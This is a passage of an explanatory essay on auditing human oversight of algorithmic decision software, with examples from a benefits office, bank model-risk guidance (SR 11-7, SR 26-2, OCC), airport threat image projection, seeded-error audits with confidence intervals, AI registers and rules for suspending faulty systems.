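The AI Act mostly avoids the problem because its duties depend on a system's purpose. It exempts some listed systems that only perform preparatory or narrow procedural tasks and don't materially influence a decision, so a company might describe a recommendation as mere preparation. But the exemption never covers systems that profile individuals, as a fraud-scoring system does.

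Regulators could instead define meaningful review more strictly, but the rate at which reviewers agree with an algorithm is a poor measure of it. Green notes that some official guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that nobody is really deciding, yet careful reviewers would also agree often with an accurate system. If the law required more disagreement, a caseworker could comply by overriding a few correct recommendations each week. The number of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch would be much harder to fake, but an office would have to audit its reviewers to count them.

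## Testing whether an organisation's confidence is deserved

The benefits office can count how many wrong recommendations its caseworkers catch, but it should start collecting evidence before it buys the software. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), too many American state officials take claims about AI's benefits at face value and plan how to introduce a system before deciding whether to use one.

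### Before the contract

The most direct test is to try the software on the office's own claims. The vendor scores 500 randomly chosen recent claims, and investigators look into all 500 without seeing the scores. The office can't rely on its old records, because it only knows the truth about claims that somebody investigated. A fraud that nobody noticed is recorded as an honest claim, so software that spotted it would seem wrong.

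Hospitals that relied on Epic's figures when they bought its first sepsis model could have run a similar test beforehand. Such tests aren't cheap, and the sample can still be too small. If only 2% of claims are fraudulent, investigating 500 randomly chosen claims will turn up about ten frauds, too few for a reliable estimate of how many the software misses.

The test should include the people who will use the system. In 2014, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress, found that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had assessed some airport body scanners without including the performance of the officers who used them. These scanners mark a suspicious spot on a generic outline of a passenger, and an officer then has to find out what is there. GAO recommended measuring scanners and officers together before buying the next generation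 of scanners.

The contract then has to let the office keep testing the system. The office needs permission to run test cases and give the results to outside auditors, access to the vendor's list of known errors, and notice of every new version. The contract should avoid charges like those the Post Office had to pay for Horizon records beyond a yearly limit. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes defining when a change to a government system's model amounts to changing the rule it applies, and requiring a new official process when that happens. The benefits office could write a simpler version into its contract, such as a full retest whenever an update changes the recommendation on more than 1% of a fixed set of claims.

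The office should also write down what the software is not for. The vendor may never have tested it on self-employed claimants, or the software may not process tenancy agreements. A written limit can fail if nobody reads it, so a better design would withhold the score from claims outside the tested range. Nobody seems to have measured how much harm contract terms or written limits prevent.

### Effective challenge in banks

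American banks have had official guidance on testing models for longer than most organisations. They use models to approve loans, detect fraud and estimate how much capital they need, and a bad one can lose them a lot of money. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, told banks to subject their models to "effective challenge". This means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed.

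Effective challenge depends on a reviewer's incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer has the wrong incentives if their bonus depends on launching the model, lacks competence if they can't follow the statistics, and lacks influence if nobody has to answer their reports. The Dutch tax lawyer Sandra Palmen could see what was wrong with the childcare cases but didn't have the influence to make her superiors act.

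Under SR 11-7, banks were generally expected to have staff with no stake in the result validate each model, including any they had bought. Validation meant examining the model's design, monitoring it in use, and comparing its predictions with what later happened. Banks were also to keep an inventory of their models and review each one at least once a year. If validation exposed a weakness, managers could restrict what the model was used for.

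On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced this guidance with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new version keeps effective challenge but drops the annual minimum and lets banks decide how often to validate their models. The regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

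SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, such as language models, or agentic AI, which takes actions by itself. A footnote excludes both as "novel and rapidly evolving". SR 26-2 also excludes simple arithmetic and most rule-based software, so it would not cover a calculation like Robodebt's.

American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that banks now have to sort out generative AI for themselves. Banks may have lost less guidance than this suggests, because SR 11-7 defined a model as having a quantitative output. A language model's written assessment of a borrower was arguably already outside that definition, though a footnote called for rigorous control of methods outside the definition.

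The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework that gives bank examiners points to consider. The title is the Trump administration's term for AI. The OCC states that the framework applies more to generative and agentic systems than to older models. The framework judges risk by what could go wrong, not by how sophisticated the technology is, so a simple rule-based program that can move money may need tighter control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

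*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, stresses that the framework creates no enforceable requirements. State regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, have their own version. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the regulators' umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers in September.

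As of late 2026, large American banks have voluntary guidance for conventional models, and examiners have non-binding material for generative ones. The regulators attribute the April revision to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. They cite no study of whether banks that challenge their models more rigorously make fewer costly mistakes, and none seems to exist.

### Why override rates mislead

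Once the software is in use, override rates are easy to collect but have the same weakness as agreement rates. If the software is wrong on 1% of claims and caseworkers override 1% of its recommendations, they may be catching every error or overriding recommendations at random.

| Out of 1,000 recommendations, 10 of them wrong | Perfect checking | Random overrides (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 10 | 10 |
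| Errors caught | 10 | 0.1 |
| Right advice overturned | 0 | 9.9 |
| Wrong final decisions | 0 | 19.8 |

An auditor who investigated the ten overrides would soon see the difference. But a caseworker who overrides only the two most obvious errors and accepts the other eight would get a perfect score on that audit, so the office also has to audit accepted recommendations.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes something similar for companies that use AI in their own research. They would take random samples of AI-generated work, record whether a person had reviewed each item, and report what share had defects and how long the defects took to find. Sampling takes a lot of work when errors are rare. If the software errs on 1% of claims, the office would have to investigate about 8,000 claims to find 80 errors.

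Review times are easier to collect and can expose some failures, since nobody can check a 20-page file in 15 seconds. But a long review is weak evidence of a good decision. In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters took longer with the worse AI without clearly making better decisions. The recorded time can also include breaks if a caseworker leaves the file open.

Override patterns can still help find faults in the software. If most justified overrides concern claimants with two employers, the office knows to test those cases next. A report that Shankar responded to in a Financial Stability Board consultation includes this kind of analysis, to detect both rubber-stamping and overrides that suggest a widespread fault. Ugale (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, likewise argues that audits of fraud detection in American agencies should examine how people use the scores as well as whether the model is accurate.

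### False bombs at the airport

An office that sees too few natural errors can seed as many as it needs. Airports have done this the longest. Real bombs are so rare that a security officer could spend a career looking at X-ray images without seeing one. Many countries therefore require threat image projection, in which the machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. An officer who spots the threat learns at once that it was not real.

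Under EU rules, an officer whose detection rate falls below a minimum has to retrain and pass an image test before screening bags again. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that officers at one European airport caught 88% of the projected threats.

That figure is useful only if the fictional threats resemble real ones. The researchers had 51 officers from the airport rate 600 of its projected images. By their ratings, 34% of the images contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying in plain view on top of a small purse. Some of the threats seemed to pass through other objects, like the heel of a shoe. The share was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags.

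Even if officers caught every unrealistic image, they must have caught about 82% of the rest to reach 88% overall, so obvious fakes alone can't explain the high rate. But even a realistic image of a stored gun may be easier to spot than a bomb that someone has hidden carefully.

Officers did much worse in undercover tests in the United States in 2015, missing weapons and explosives nearly every time, according to a photo caption in Truthout's *Government Watchdog Questions Value of Post-9/11 Travel Security Measures*. The tests took place in another country and may have involved more than X-ray images, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, the undercover tests suggest that an organisation should occasionally send through a complete false case from outside, as well as altering what reviewers see on screen.

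TSA has also had trouble collecting the results. GAO's 2016 report *Aviation Security* found that some airports' threat-image results were missing from TSA's national database in every year it examined between 2009 and 2014, which limited their use in improving training. TSA issued new procedures that October. GAO also found that other testing data were incomplete or unreliable, and criticised the lack of analysis. TSA couldn't fully evaluate its officers, even with a mature system for planting errors.

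Planted threats may also make people better at the job. People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays with known targets and told students afterwards where the target was, the students found more of the ordinary targets, with hardly any false alarms.

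In a second experiment, students searched for both Ts and Os, and their improvement on each letter depended on how often the researchers had planted it. A benefits office that planted only forged payslips might therefore make its caseworkers better at noticing forged payslips but little better at noticing other errors. Later experiments suggested that planted targets work by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone doesn't explain the gain. If so, the office should plant errors all year, because a detection rate measured during a special audit week would overstate how well caseworkers catch errors in the other 51 weeks.

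### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose an auditor plants 20 wrong recommendations among a caseworker's files and she catches 14. Her measured catch rate is 70%, but with only 20 cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. She may be missing anywhere from about one in eight errors to more than half.

The width of the interval shrinks with the square root of the number of planted errors. For a catch rate *q* and *n* planted errors, the interval extends roughly

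1.96 × √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*)

either side of the measured rate. With *q* = 0.7, getting this down to ten percentage points takes about 80 planted errors. Halving it again, to five points, takes more than 300.

An office could give each of its ten caseworkers eight planted errors and get a reasonable estimate for the whole office, provided the caseworkers don't differ too much. But eight errors are too few to judge any one caseworker. If she caught six of them, the 95% confidence interval for her detection rate would run from about 35% to 97%, and an office that disciplined staff on such figures would mostly be punishing bad luck. Airports can plant far more images per officer because each takes only seconds to inspect.

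The office also has to record how often reviewers reject correct advice. In an experiment reported in *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. About a quarter of the ratings were wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly disputed 10% of the correct ratings.

Suppose caseworkers with the same two rates review 1,000 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. They would catch four or five of the errors and dispute 99 correct recommendations, so fewer than one in twenty of their objections would be justified. Reporting the catch rate without the false alarms would hide this. The experts' stated disagreement was also a poor guide to whether they revised their own ratings. They did so in 21% of cases when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right. An audit should therefore record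 final decisions as well as any doubts reviewers express.

The choice of planted errors also affects the result. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Human reviewers may miss different kinds of error, but an auditor who plants only false statements won't find out whether reviewers notice missing information. In the benefits office, some of the planted errors should be "pay" recommendations on files that lack an essential document.

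Litvak didn't count false alarms, and nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble the mistakes in real papers. An office can make its planted errors more realistic by reusing ones its software has made before, though these leave out any that nobody has discovered yet. Even with these weaknesses, a seeded audit would let an organisation subject to Article 14 of the EU AI Act measure how often its overseers catch errors, which the article doesn't require.

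### Registers that depend on self-reporting

Most of this evidence stays inside the organisation unless someone publishes it. Some governments require agencies to list the AI systems they use. A claimant or journalist can learn from such a list that a system exists, which they need to know before they can question it. According to Caputo, the American federal inventory for 2025 listed 3,611 uses of AI, and agencies classed 445 of them as high-impact.

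Such counts can be unreliable. California's agencies report their use of "high-risk" decision systems to the state technology department every year, and in 2025 they reported none. Johnson (2026), in *California admits using high-risk AI*, found that the reported number had risen to six, including systems the state had failed to report the year before, so part of the increase was a correction to the 2025 count.

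The earlier figure of zero included only systems that agencies had disclosed, and the new figure of six may be too low for the same reason. Agencies can usually avoid the scrutiny and extra work that come with reporting a high-risk system by leaving it out, at least until someone notices the omission. Staff may also honestly disagree about what counts as high-risk, or not know that software they bought years ago qualifies. DHS had similar discretion when it decided that 46 uses presumed to be high-impact were not.

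An outside auditor could check a register against purchase records, which are harder to leave a system out of because somebody had to pay the vendor. The entries could also be more detailed. Caputo proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each system's purpose, testing, monitoring and versions, and that courts defer to an agency's use of AI if the agency has audited the system to a set standard. This would reward agencies for collecting evidence, but a court could end up deferring to a poor audit. There is little sign yet that registers alone reduce errors, and California's first count couldn't have done so because there was nothing in it to check.

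### Who can switch it off

An audit that finds a serious fault is of little use if nobody has the authority to stop the software. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend making one named person responsible for a system's safety and deciding in advance which failures would mean halting it or restoring an earlier version. In the benefits office, that person shouldn't be the manager whose savings target depends on the software, for the same reason that banks separate validation from development.

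The decision to suspend the software also shouldn't depend on what the software reports about itself. Shankar argues that the trigger that alerts an overseer, the information the overseer sees and the ability to interrupt should all be independent of the system. A rule that suspended the fraud software when its average stated confidence fell would fail this test, because it relies on the software's own confidence scores, which can be high even when the software is wrong.

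Suppose instead that the office fully investigates 200 randomly chosen recommendations every month. It expects an error rate of 1%, or two errors, and suspends the software if it finds six or more.

| True error rate | Chance of suspension in a given month |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% |
| 2% | 21% |
| 5% | 94% |

At the expected rate, this rule would stop the software needlessly about once every five years. It would almost certainly detect a jump to 5% within two months, but could easily take several months to detect a doubling of the rate. A lower threshold would react sooner but cause more needless suspensions. The office has to decide how to balance the two, and it will probably decide more sensibly before anyone's budget depends on the decision.

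To suspend a system, an organisation also needs another way to do the work. Morrison Foerster notes that the OCC framework suggests banks test how they would suspend important systems and carry on without them. If caseworkers have lost the skills to work without the software, the person with the authority to stop it may not dare to. Nobody seems to have studied whether organisations with stopping rules halt faulty systems sooner. The closest thing to an established rule is the one at European airports, which takes the officer off screen duty but does not take the machine out of use.

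Random audits can miss an error that affects a small group, so complaints are useful evidence too. The people affected often know facts that the office doesn't. But complaints can't give an error rate. If the software wrongly flags 40 honest claimants and one in ten complains, the office will see four complaints and may think the problem is minor. People whom the software wrongly pays won't complain.

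Complaints are more useful for deciding which cases to check. The office could keep them in a single log, sorted by type of claim, and re-examine 100 closed cases of a given type whenever three complaints about that type are found to be justified. At the Post Office, a shared log open to someone outside the department demanding money from subpostmasters would have shown that their problems with Horizon were not isolated.
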